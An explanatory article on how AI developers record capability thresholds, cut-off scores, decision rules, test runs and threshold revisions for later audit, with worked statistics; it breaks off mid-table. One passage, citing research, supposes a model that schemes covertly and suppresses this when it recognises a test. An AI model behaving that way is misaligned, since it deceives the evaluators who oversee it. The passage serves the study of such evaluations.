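# Documentation and traceability of AI evaluations: recording thresholds, methods, results and decisions for audit

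## What an evaluation record is and what it is for

An evaluation record is the set of documents and logs that an AI developer keeps about a test of a model and the decision based on that test. Developers test large AI models before release, partly for dangerous abilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon. They use the results to decide whether to release the model and with which safeguards. They keep the record so that someone else can check that decision later.

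A reviewer from a regulator, a court, an outside audit firm or the company's own board might start work two years after a model's release. She would want to know what threshold the company set for an acceptable result, how it ran the test, what the results were, and who decided to release the model and on what grounds. By then the people who ran the test may have left and the company may have withdrawn the model, so she would have to work mostly from the files.

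An evaluation is a planned test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. An invented case shows what a record of one should contain. Suppose a company gave its model 100 questions about rescuing failed virology experiments because its safety policy contains a capability threshold, a description in words of a level of ability at which the company will act. Here the threshold might be "gives real help to a novice who is trying to make a pathogen", and the action might be to add filters. A test result can't be compared directly with a phrase like that, so the company also needs a cut-off score, the score on this test that it will use to decide whether the ability is present or absent. Suppose the cut-off was 60 correct answers and the model got 54, so the company released it without the filters.

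Each run of the test produces a run log, the raw record of inputs, outputs, settings and scores. The company then publishes a model report (also called a model card or system card), which includes the 54 among many other results. Somebody senior approves the release, and the decision record lists that person's name, the date, the evidence and any conditions. An audit trail links all of this in chronological order, from the cut-off to the run, the approval and the deployed version of the model.

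Outsiders usually see only the model report. The reviewer can learn from it that the score of 54 was below the threshold of 60, but she may not be able to tell whether the company chose the threshold before or after it saw the score, whether it released the same model it tested, or whether anyone objected.

### Four properties that are easy to confuse

People praise records as transparent, reproducible, traceable or auditable, often as if the words were interchangeable. It helps to keep them apart:

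- Transparency: other people can see the information.
- Reproducibility: other people can repeat the work and get the same result.
- Traceability: someone can follow a decision back to the evidence, methods and people behind it.
- Auditability: an outsider can check the work against a criterion.

A record can have any one of these and lack another. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, published a short fact sheet about a classifier that estimates how toxic an online comment will seem to readers. Anyone can see there that the first version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". But the training data are proprietary, so an outsider cannot rebuild the classifier. The sheet is transparent, and the training behind it is not reproducible. (The test is easier to repeat, since the test set is open source.)

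Work can be reproducible without being traceable. Many engineering teams use experiment trackers, programs that log the settings, datasets, code versions and scores of each run. A good log lets a colleague repeat the run. But *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) points out that these tools often omit who approved a change, under what conditions and why. *From Spectrum Regulation to Computational Enforcement* (2026), a paper on software that allocates radio frequencies, makes a similar distinction between regenerating a result from the same inputs and code and explaining a decision in relation to the rule that applies. Its experiments test regeneration and the links from results to inputs, but not procedural fairness.

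In large companies, evaluations are probably often traceable without being transparent. A firm's own auditors may be able to trace every release back to the tests behind it, while the public sees nothing. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) note in *Can AI be Auditable?* that companies rarely share internal audit results with outsiders.

Medical devices are a clear example of auditability. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) describes how US law requires device makers to keep a design history file with evidence of each design review, verification and change. An inspector can compare that file with the legal requirements without repeating any tests, so the design would remain auditable even if the prototypes were gone and nobody could reproduce the results.

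An audit needs a record of the criterion the system had to meet. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, discuss the dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that the score wrongly marked Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The vendor replied that a given score predicted reoffending about equally well in both groups. Both sides could support their numbers. When two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score generally cannot meet both standards at once. More data would not have settled the dispute, because there was no agreed record of which standard COMPAS had to meet.

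Authors do not keep to these four meanings, which makes promises hard to compare. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "auditability" to mean that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify what an AI agent did, which is close to traceability as defined above. In interviews for *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026), one builder of AI systems used "transparency" to mean that others could replicate the findings, while another stressed tracing how a system had used data. A company that calls its testing "transparent" or "auditable" may mean any of these.

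Traceability is the property the reviewer needs most. The idea comes from engineering, where the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207 defines it as the degree to which one can establish a relationship between items such as a requirement and the check that verifies it. Joshua Kroll (2021) argues in *Outlining Traceability* that one must also establish how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose, and connect the mechanical records to the human decisions behind them. In the invented case, that means a path from the approval to the score of 54, from the score to the run log, and from the log to the cut-off of 60 and the reason for choosing it. Without that reason, the reviewer can confirm that the company followed its rule but cannot tell whether the rule made sense.

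The path may also cross company boundaries, for instance when a contractor runs the test. Singh, Cobbe and Norval use the term "decision provenance" for tracing what went into a decision and what followed from it across connected systems. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) recounts their argument that inspecting a model alone is too narrow for accountability.

Even complete traceability only leads a reviewer to the company's justification, which she still has to evaluate herself. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) cites a definition under which each element of a software product "establishes its reason for existing", and then observes that the record contains no assessment of whether that reason is good.

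### Why accountability needs records

Cobbe and colleagues follow the political scientist Mark Bovens in treating accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which is entitled to ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In the invented case, the actor is the company, or the executive who approved the release. The forum could be a regulator, a court or the board, and the consequences could range from a fine to a lost job. The model itself cannot be the actor. Raji and colleagues write that algorithms are not moral or legal agents, but that the organisations that design and deploy them can answer for them.

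Each part of this relationship depends on records. If no document names the person who approved the release, the forum does not know whom to question. If the company kept no notes at the time, the forum gets an account the company wrote afterwards, when it knew the outcome and had an interest in how events looked. A penalty is hard to defend if nobody can establish what the company knew when it decided.

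This reasoning underlies what Cobbe and colleagues call reviewability. They treat an automated decision system as a process with human and technical parts, running from the first idea through to use, consequences and investigation, and want records from all of it. Two pieces of their advice apply directly to evaluations. First, the record should contain what people actually did, which may differ from what they planned. If the test plan called for ten attempts at each question and the team managed three before the computing budget ran out, the record should show three. Second, they warn that too much information can hide things as well as too little. Ten million lines of run log with no index would satisfy a demand for openness but be nearly useless to a court, so what to record and present depends on who will use it.

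How long records are kept also matters. *AI System Documentation* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), treats record-keeping within evaluation as the basis of "end to end" accountability. It recommends that developers keep records for as long as a system is in development or use, and for some years after. Respondents to NTIA's consultation suggested periods from three years to at least seven. With any of these periods, the reviewer who arrives two years after release would still find the files. Some laws, including the EU's AI Act, now make certain records compulsory.

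Even perfect records do not create accountability if nobody has the right to open them, and publishing them does not by itself create a forum with the power to act on them. Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML Reference Document* says that documentation directly serves transparency and can support goals such as traceability and reproducibility, but that transparency alone does not guarantee good outcomes.

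### From datasheets to audit trails

Before 2018, machine learning had no standard way to document a dataset or a model. Three proposals appeared that year, each borrowing from older industries or resembling their practice.

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) adapts a practice from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results. It lists questions for dataset builders about why they made the dataset, who paid for it, how they collected the data and what is missing. Builders are meant to answer by hand, partly to make them think. The paper also rules out some uses that matter to a reviewer, namely tracking provenance or versions and proving what a dataset contains.

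Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues at IBM (2018) based their proposal in *FactSheets* on the supplier's declaration of conformity, a document in which a manufacturer states, from its own tests, that a product meets a standard. They argued that suppliers should not choose their own metrics and testing conditions, since they may choose flattering ones. They also asked for a record of lineage, so that a user or regulator could find out which version of a service was running at any past moment, how often the supplier had retrained it and why. A supplier could add test results to a FactSheet but never remove any, and each change to the service would start a new version of the sheet.

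Model cards, proposed by Mitchell and colleagues, are one- or two-page documents that describe a model's intended uses and report its test results for different groups of people. Of all such proposals, this one's name caught on most widely. One of the prompts asks for any decision thresholds and why the developers chose them. Here a threshold is the point at which a classifier switches from "no" to "yes", rather than a capability threshold, but the reviewer asks for the same information. The sample card for a smile detector reports all results at a threshold of 0.5, chosen because the four kinds of error all fall in the same range there, between 0.04 and 0.14. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on its writer's honesty. They also intended the card to accompany a model after a careful review had found that the foreseeable benefits outweighed the risks. The card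 does not document that review, including who took part and what they argued.

Raji and colleagues proposed a framework for companies to audit their own AI systems before launch. It has five stages (scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection), each with its own documents, which together form a "transparency trail". One document records who took part and what they contributed, so that later investigators know whom to contact. The framework recognizes that auditors sometimes find the documentation spread across several teams, or missing, and then have to make the team write it or write it themselves. Documents written afterwards can repair a process, but they are much weaker evidence of what people knew at the time.

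Datasheets and model cards are now widely used. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) counts more than 2,000 citations for each and notes that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, has adopted model cards. Newer standards such as STREAM, from 2025, specify in far more detail what a model report should contain.

Ojewale and colleagues call datasheets, model cards and FactSheets snapshots. Each summarises a model or system at one release, and people often compile it by hand from internal notes and dashboards. A snapshot can be accurate and still leave out the order of events. Suppose the company in the invented case set its cut-off at 50 in January, and the model scored 54 in February. In March the company raised the cut-off to 60, perhaps for a good reason, and in April it published a model report with a cut-off of 60 and a score of 54. Both numbers are correct,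 but the report doesn't show that the cut-off changed after the test. Ojewale and colleagues define an audit trail as a chronological, tamper-evident record of technical events and governance decisions. It would hold a dated entry for each step and the name of whoever approved the change, so a reviewer would know to ask why the cut-off was raised.

A series of snapshots only partly fills the gap. The toxicity classifier's card gives results for versions 1 and 5, so a reader can see that performance improved, but not who judged version 1 good enough to release. FactSheets come closest to a trail because they keep old results, so grouping them with the rest is a little harsh. But their lineage items cover versions, retraining and test results more than approvals.

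Ojewale and colleagues illustrate the practical difference with a hypothetical bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank's compliance team needs to know which version of the model was answering, which prompts and settings were active, who had approved them and whether anyone had pushed through an emergency fix. In many deployments that information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads, and somebody has to work out the sequence of events afterwards.

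## Setting and justifying a threshold before the test

The invented company released its model without filters because the model scored 54, below the cut-off of 60. A reviewer will want to know how the company chose 60 and what it had said it would do on either side of that score. A good record states three things, each derived from the one before: the capability threshold, the cut-off score, and a decision rule, which sets out what the company will do for each possible result.

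### From words to a number to an action

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a comparison by the evaluation organisation METR, found capability thresholds in every company policy it studied. A typical one appears in Anthropic's September 2026 system card for its model Claude Mythos 5.1. A model crosses the "CB-1" threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential.

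To turn "significantly help" into a cut-off score, a company needs a threat model, which sets out who might cause the harm, how, and where they would get stuck. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes how developers map the pathways to harm and then build tests for particular steps.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, gives a hypothetical example. A small group with no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000 tries to synthesise a dangerous pathogen. An AI developer assumes that laboratory technique is a major barrier for such a group, and that a model giving PhD-level advice on technique would be worrying, so it tests its model on troubleshooting virology experiments. Undergraduates score 60% on this test, and the developer reasons that a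 model scoring lower can't be giving PhD-level advice.

Nobody can check whether an amateur with an AI model could build a bioweapon, so evaluators use proxies such as a multiple-choice test. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, concedes that capability thresholds may be fairly abstract and that designing tests for them takes an enormous amount of threat modelling. Each step in linking a test to the threat is a judgement that could be wrong. The hard part of building a weapon may be buying the materials, for instance, rather than having the knowledge the test measures. The developer in the example admits that about 30% of the questions concern techniques that most misuse would not need. A reviewer can only challenge these judgements if the record contains them.

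In practice, written thresholds are often only weakly linked to tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic a score of only 25% for defining its thresholds quantitatively. According to the paper, even the most precise threshold, on AI research, lacked an explanation of how the company would measure it.

The decision rule turns numbers into actions. With one test it can be a single line: below 60%, release without filters; otherwise, add them. Companies run many tests, though, and then the rule has to say how results combine. In another of McCaslin and colleagues' examples, a developer moves a model to a higher risk tier if at least three of these hold:

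- the model beats the average human expert on two or more benchmarks
- it raises novices' success by at least 30 percentage points
- testers get past its safeguards in at least 40% of attempts
- internal testing finds a major increase in threat in four or more scenarios
- more than half of an expert panel want stronger safeguards

This is clear, but it lets reassuring results outweigh an alarming one. If novices' success rose by 80 points and no other condition on the list was met, the model would stay in the lower tier. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this with overrides. If a system takes unsafe actions in at least 20% of cases, its safety rating drops to zero and the evaluator flags it as unsuitable for deployment under the tested conditions, however well it did elsewhere.

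A rule also needs an outcome for unclear results. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) presents a classifier that answers yes, no or "to be decided", because a forced choice hides uncertainty and a wrong commitment can do more harm than an unnecessary delay. The system's log records the threshold in force separately from the model's probabilities, so a reviewer can reconstruct how the system reached its answer. The same practice would suit a capability test, where the rule should specify who investigates an unclear result and whether the release waits for them.

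### Ruling out and ruling in

A test result rules a capability out if it is strong enough evidence that the model lacks the capability, and rules it in if it is strong enough evidence that the model has it. Many tests can do only one of these. A model that fails an easy quiz on laboratory technique almost certainly can't guide a real experiment, but a good score shows much less, because real experiments are harder than quizzes. So in the example with the 60% cut-off, a score below 60% is strong evidence against the capability, while a higher score is only weak evidence for it, and more testing is needed.

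Success on a hard, realistic test is more conclusive than failure. If novices with the model can carry out a difficult but harmless procedure in a real laboratory, and novices without it can't, the model can help novices. If both groups fail, the model might still be able to help, because the participants may have written poor prompts or run out of time.

The Mythos 5.1 system card reports two automated tests relevant to CB-2, Anthropic's higher threshold, which a model crosses if it can substitute for the scarce specialists that a team would need to develop a novel weapon. One test is on designing RNA sequences and the other is on predicting which modified virus shells will assemble. Anthropic describes both as "necessary but insufficient" indicators. A clear failure would have been good evidence that the model was below CB-2, but a pass could not settle whether it had crossed the threshold.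 Anthropic set one cut-off for the RNA test at the 75th percentile of human participants, and the cut-off for the virus test at the score of a standard protein model. Mythos 5.1 exceeded both, so Anthropic turned to human experts who had worked with the model. Based on their evidence, it concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2, citing weak original ideas and poor strategic judgement among other failings.

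That reasoning is consistent, but it shifted the decision to evidence that had no cut-off. The experts had rated the model's help from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median was 2. It would have been easy to write down beforehand which ratings would count as crossing CB-2, but the card names no rating that would have reversed the verdict. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agreed with the conclusion but raised concerns that it depended so heavily on subjective judgements from possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom had rated the model's help with chemical weapons.

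Showing that a model lacks a capability is generally harder than showing that it has one. A success demonstrates the capability, but a failure shows only that the model failed with the evaluators' prompts and tools. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) notes that arguments for a system's safety often assume that a model which does not show a capability in tests probably can't do harm with it. Because users may later find better prompts or connect the model to new tools, *Safety Cases* (2024) says developers who argue from inability should demonstrate a large margin of safety, which means a score far below the cut-off.

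Even a sound threshold can give a false all-clear if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example involving scheming, where a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. The developer will accept scheming in at most 10% of cases, and the test finds 5%. Other evidence suggests that the model schemes 20 percentage points more often in real use, which would make the true rate 25%. If a model could suppress the behaviour during a test, the record needs some evidence about whether it did.

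The number of attempts matters too. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat a claim of absence as a one-sided statistical test. The evaluator chooses a worrying success rate, *p₀*, assumes the model's true rate is at least that high, and claims absence only if results as low as those observed would then be improbable. If the true rate were *p₀*, the chance of *n* failures in a row would be (1 − *p₀*)ⁿ. If *p₀* is 1%, this chance falls below 5% at 299 attempts, so fifty failures in a row would be weak evidence of absence. If the model succeeds once, the evaluator needs 473 attempts. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found that several widely cited reports of missing capabilities had too little statistical power for the thresholds they implied.

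They also offer a sequential version that lets the evaluator check results as they come in and stop early. It needs up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the capability is absent. The stopping rule should be recorded before the first attempt, since otherwise a company could stop when it liked the score.

### Where the number comes from

Human performance is probably the most natural basis for a cut-off. Beating experts suggests that a model could replace one, while beating novices suggests at least that its answers contain something a novice wouldn't know. People also improve more slowly than models, so the comparison stays fairly stable. For a test of practical virology knowledge, Anthropic set the cut-off at the experts' average score of 0.221, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58.

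A human baseline is itself a measurement, often from a handful of people. In one of McCaslin and colleagues' invented examples, 15 experts average 62%, with a 95% confidence interval from 51.7% to 72.3%, so a cut-off at 62% could be about ten points too high or too low. Bored or rushed participants set a low bar, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is, while generous conditions make it look less dangerous. The outside review of Mythos 5.1 estimated that human participants in the RNA task had two to ten times the resources of the model, so the comparison may understate what the model can do.

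A company can also ask experts on the threat what score would concern them. McCaslin and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which eight biosecurity experts agree, after three rounds of questions, that 45–65% is moderately concerning and anything higher is highly concerning. This ties the threshold to the harm more closely than using test-takers' average score does, but it is still a matter of opinion. It also depends on a clear threat model. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises companies for thresholds that don't specify whether the attacker using the model is a novice or an expert. The same score could be harmless in one case and serious in the other. The Frontier Model Forum points out that threat models for AI-enabled cyberattacks need regular updates, so the experts' answer may become outdated.

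In principle, the best justification would start from how much risk the company will tolerate. Google DeepMind (2025) says that its risk assessments include explicit determinations of whether a risk is acceptable. Suppose a company will accept a 0.1% chance per year that its model causes a catastrophe, and believes that ten groups a year will try to cause one. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by at most 0.01 percentage points. But nobody knows what benchmark score corresponds to that increase, and the number of groups is also a guess. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation research, found no universal threshold or "safety floor" in the evidence it reviewed.

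In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose dividing people's performance with the model by their performance without it, a measure that is closer to harm than a quiz score. They suggest a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect worth worrying about. The ratio is the same for a rise from 1% to 5% as for a rise from 15% to 75%, so the record needs to include the underlying rates as well.

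The easiest way to justify a threshold is to point to an earlier model that caused no disaster. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for developers well behind the leaders, lets them treat a model as safe from catastrophic risk partly because it scores substantially lower than the frontier models of early 2024 and than human experts. That seems reasonable when the reference point is fixed, but it fails if each release is compared with the one before. A company that lets each release score three points higher than the last will have allowed a rise of up to 15 points after five releases without breaking its rule. McCaslin and colleagues warn of this "ratcheting" effect, and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* similarly criticizes frameworks that compare new models only with existing ones.

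Comparing two models takes more data than checking one against a fixed limit. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the rate of harmful answers from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,679 prompts per model. A test using HarmBench, a popular set of 400 prompts, would detect that drop less than a fifth of the time. Yet 400 prompts without one harmful answer would be enough to conclude, at the usual 95% confidence, that a single model's rate on such prompts is below 1%. A company with a small test may therefore be better off using a fixed limit than claiming that a new model is "no worse than last time".

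However a threshold is justified, the record should state what score a model with no ability could get. On a test with four options per question, guessing gives 25%, but the figure is not always so obvious. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined R-Judge, a test in which models label records of AI agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. A common summary score for such tests, F1, combines the share of unsafe cases a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69, higher than five real models that can tell some safe cases from unsafe ones. A threshold of 0.65 would have looked demanding, even though this program would have met it without reading the records.

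### What STREAM asks for

STREAM, short for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports", sets out what a model report should say about its evaluations. A group from METR, Stanford, the biosecurity group SecureBio, the research organisation GovAI and other organisations developed it from an earlier checklist by one member, Luca Righetti. They revised their draft after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version covers only benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It has 28 criteria in six categories: relevance to a threat, construction and grading of the test, elicitation, the model's performance, baseline performance, and interpretation of the results. A report earns 1 point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*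 (2025) has since compared recent model reports with the standard.

Under the threshold criterion, which is part of relevance, a report earns partial credit if it says whether a score on the test could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability. An example is "A low score would strongly suggest that the model cannot help novices." For full credit, the report must also give the score ranges that would indicate that the capability is present or absent, briefly justify them, and state whether the company set them before or after running the test. If the company interprets the scores differently from the test's designer, it should disclose that. A report that says a test contributed little to the safety assessment gets full credit without any of these details.

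The timing of the choice matters because several thresholds are usually defensible. Suppose a model scores 57% on a test where novices average 60%, and an expert panel has said that worry starts at 45%. A company that chooses its threshold after seeing the score can pick the novice average and sincerely give a respectable reason for it, but the model was never going to fail a threshold chosen this way. If the company had committed to 60% beforehand, the model could have exceeded it and failed, so a score of 57% would be some evidence of safety.

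STREAM doesn't require a company to set its threshold before the test. It grades the reporting and leaves readers to judge the quality of the evaluation, so a report stating that the threshold was chosen afterwards can still earn the full point. Readers should give a "pass" against such a threshold much less weight.

Another criterion, under interpretation, covers what evidence would have changed the company's overall conclusion. For full credit, the report must say whether the company preregistered this by publishing its interpretation in advance or lodging it with a credible third party. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* criticises OpenAI on this point. OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats. Its o3 model matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, but OpenAI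 did not say what results would have led it to conclude that the model could already give novices that help.

### A score of 57% against a cut-off of 60%

A threshold fixed before the test can still leave choices to make afterwards. Suppose the invented company lengthens its test to 200 questions and writes that a score under 60% rules out the capability. Its next model answers 114 correctly, or 57%.

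The 200 questions are a sample of all the laboratory problems the company could have asked, and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error measures how much such scores typically vary. For a proportion *p* on *n* independent questions, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Here it is √(0.57 × 0.43/200), or about 3.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from roughly 50% to 64%.

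The company's rule, "a score under 60%", could refer to either the score itself (the point estimate) or the upper end of the interval. The company would clear the model under the first reading, because 57% is under 60%, but not under the second, because 64% is over 60%. The same ambiguity applied to the company's earlier model, which scored 54 out of 100 with an interval from about 44% to 64%.

The two rules differ a lot in how often they clear a worrying model. A model whose true rate is exactly 60% will score under 60% on 200 questions nearly half the time, and the first rule will then clear it. Its chance of being cleared under the second rule is less than 3%. The second rule also fails to clear some harmless models, because it requires a score of 53% or lower, which a model with a true rate of 55% would get only about three times in ten.

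Using more questions narrows the interval. For the interval around a score of 57% to end below 60%, its half-width has to shrink from about 7 points to 3, which takes about 1,050 questions. Even then, a model with a true rate of 57% would score higher than that about half the time, and its interval would not end below 60%. For an 80% chance that it does, the company would need around 2,100 questions. Running the same 200 questions five times can't replace adding new ones, because it averages out the randomness in the model's answers but not the chance variation in which questions the company wrote. Ten questions about one experiment also provide less information than ten unrelated ones.

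The record should therefore include the confidence level and the kind of interval. A one-sided 95% bound, which sets only an upper limit, is about 63% for a result of 57% on 200 questions. The company still couldn't clear the model, but about 740 questions with the same result would now be enough.

The justification for a threshold should also say which mistake the company most wants to avoid. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that safety studies should reverse the usual priorities of behavioural science, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. They recommend enough participants for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest worrying effect. If a study finds no significant effect, they call for an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect lies within limits set beforehand. By contrast, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026)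 sets a strict significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims. That level makes sense for a claim that an AI tutor raises grades, but would make it harder to establish that a model helps people make weapons.

When a company tests several capabilities at once, how strictly it should correct for multiple tests depends on what it assumes at the start. Vaccaro and colleagues assume that the model gives no dangerous help, and they recommend lenient corrections because a strict one could hide a real danger. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi assume that the capability is present, so they supply formal corrections, such as dividing the permitted error rate by the number of tests, which make a false all-clear less likely. With five capabilities and a worrying rate of 1%, their approach would require the model to fail 459 times in a row on each, instead of 299. Both recommendations are cautious, and a reviewer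 needs to know which assumption the company started from.

### Recording every attempt

Even a precise rule fails if the company can run the test repeatedly and report only the result it likes. Suppose a model has the worrying capability, and the company has five versions of the test with different prompts, tools or sets of questions. Each version has a 20% chance of giving a score low enough to clear the model. If the versions are independent, the chance that at least one clears it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A report containing only that version would look the same as one from a company that ran a single test and got a passing result.

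Real versions share a model and usually many questions, so their results are not independent and the true figure would be lower than 67%. It would still be above 20% unless all five versions always led to the same verdict. This can happen without dishonesty if an engineer discards four runs because a tool crashed or a prompt seemed badly worded, then checks the fifth less carefully for faults.

The remedy is to log every attempt, including abandoned ones, with the reason for discarding any of them, and to state in advance which score counts. For dangerous capabilities, the highest score is a sensible choice, since an attacker can also try several approaches. The company in this example would then clear the model only if all five versions passed, and the chance of that is about 1 in 3,000. McCaslin and colleagues ask for reports to include results from alternative test conditions, partly to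 guard against cherry-picking.

### Preregistration and the problem of stale numbers

A company can show that it set its rule before the test by giving a third party the test plan, the cut-off scores and the rule in advance. Psychology and other fields took up this practice after many published findings failed to replicate. Some AI researchers also use it. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, registered its protocol on a public site with a time stamp and lists its deviations from the plan.

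Publishing the plan for a weapons test could be risky, because the plan might help an attacker. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that national AI safety institutes host a secure register, with restricted access and independent review of the methods before data collection starts. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes registration with an authority for a different purpose, to screen for restricted research. It mentions that registration leaves less room for plausible deniability, a benefit that would also apply to evaluations. A company that had registered a 60% cut-off couldn't easily claim later that it had always meant 65%.

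A developer might object, with some reason, that fixed thresholds quickly become outdated in this field. Vaccaro and colleagues themselves note that models advance from week to week, while a large study with human participants can take months. Anthropic's card gives several examples of ageing tests. In the RNA task, the company found new measures that separate recent models better than the old ones, but it kept its thresholds on the old measures for consistency and set none for the new. It plans to drop a test on evading DNA screening because it doubts that the results reflect biological reality. Its most concrete tests of AI research ability have saturated, meaning that models now score too near the top for the tests to tell them apart. A company that kept last year's thresholds regardless could end up carefully documenting a test that is no longer meaningful.

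Preregistration fixes a threshold for one run, and the company can register a different one before the next. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* lets evaluators revise thresholds between cycles, with a new version of the protocol each time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updates to two of the company's capability thresholds, so revision already happens. STREAM even accepts a change of interpretation after registration if the company acknowledges it. The reader can then see both versions and judge the reason for the change.

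*Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), an experiment with economies of AI agents, shows how a fast-moving project can set its decision rule before testing. Its authors posted their plan and decision rule in a public code repository before the runs to which they applied. The rule allowed a pass, a clean negative, or an unresolved result. If the result was unresolved, they had to name the obstacle and say what would remove it. They then amended the plan three times, once because a model provider rejected a setting they used, once to fix inconsistencies in the plan, and once because their checks had found faults in the procedure. Each amendment has its own dated entry.

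Registering a cut-off before the test seems to add little work. The cut-off and its justification take a few sentences, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that automation could make registration much faster than the ethics and drug-trial reviews it resembles. Long human trials are a harder case. For these, Vaccaro and colleagues propose forecasting a new model's effect from inexpensive benchmark scores and running the full trial only for spot checks or when the forecast exceeds a predetermined level. The company could register that level as a cut-off too.

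Preregistering a threshold does not ensure that it was chosen without knowledge of the likely score. Developers often test several snapshots of a model during training, as Anthropic does, so staff may have a good idea of the score by the time of the final run. A company could register a threshold of 60% on Monday, run the final test on Tuesday and truthfully report that the threshold came first, even though the previous week's snapshot had scored 56%. The log of the agent-economy experiment addresses this with a column listing, for each version of the plan, which results the researchers had not yet seen.

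## Recording changes to thresholds and close calls

A company that revises its thresholds between releases needs to record the revisions as well as the thresholds. A usable entry includes the old and new wording, the date, the reason, who approved the change, and which models the company judged under each version.

Take the invented company that set its cut-off at 50 in January, got a score of 54 in February and raised the cut-off to 60 in March. A good entry for the March change might look like this:

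- Old wording: 50 or more correct answers out of 100 count as real help to a novice
- New wording: 60 or more
- In force from: 14 March
- Reason: eleven of the questions contained hints to their own answers
- Approved by: the head of safety, by name
- Models judged: the previous model (41) under the old wording; the current one (54, tested on 20 February) under the new

The dates show that the score came first. That alone doesn't make the change dishonest, because eleven easy marks are a real fault in a test. With this entry and the run log, a reviewer can check whether the fault explains the change. She drops the eleven questions and applies the original 50% cut-off to the other 89. If the model got all eleven right, it answered 43 of the 89, or 48%, and the company would have cleared it anyway. If it got only five of them right, it answered 49 of the 89, or 55%, which is over the original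 cut-off, so the company cleared it only because the cut-off changed.

### Learning or moving the line

The most useful thing a company can add to a record of a threshold change is the verdict under both the old and new thresholds. Comparing the two shows whether the change affected the release decision. If it did, the stated reason for the change has to be strong enough to justify that decision.

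A reader can judge the reason by asking whether the company would have made the same change if the model had scored 30. Faulty questions would justify a change at any score, and a company that found some would presumably rescore its older models too. A claim that the old threshold was too cautious is harder to assess, because people tend to notice excessive caution when it is about to work against them.

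Loosening a threshold can be right. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that if companies could never make their rules more lenient, they would have to start with lenient ones. But he wants a much higher bar for changes, especially when a release is pending, and thinks companies should sometimes honour a threshold they now think is silly. He expects that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, the developer would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it.

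Anthropic's first safety policy required evaluations every three months, and in 2024 one round finished three days late. That October, the company extended the interval to six months. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) lists the missed deadline and the extension together and gives its reason for the change, which is that the short interval led to rushed testing. Readers may find that reason convenient, but they have the information they need to question it.

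### Five versions of one policy

The *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, contains the company's capability thresholds. The company rewrote it as version 3.0 in February 2026 and had reached version 3.4 by July. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors. Anthropic promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect and to log the differences.

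| Version | In force from | Automated AI research | Novel chemical and biological weapons |
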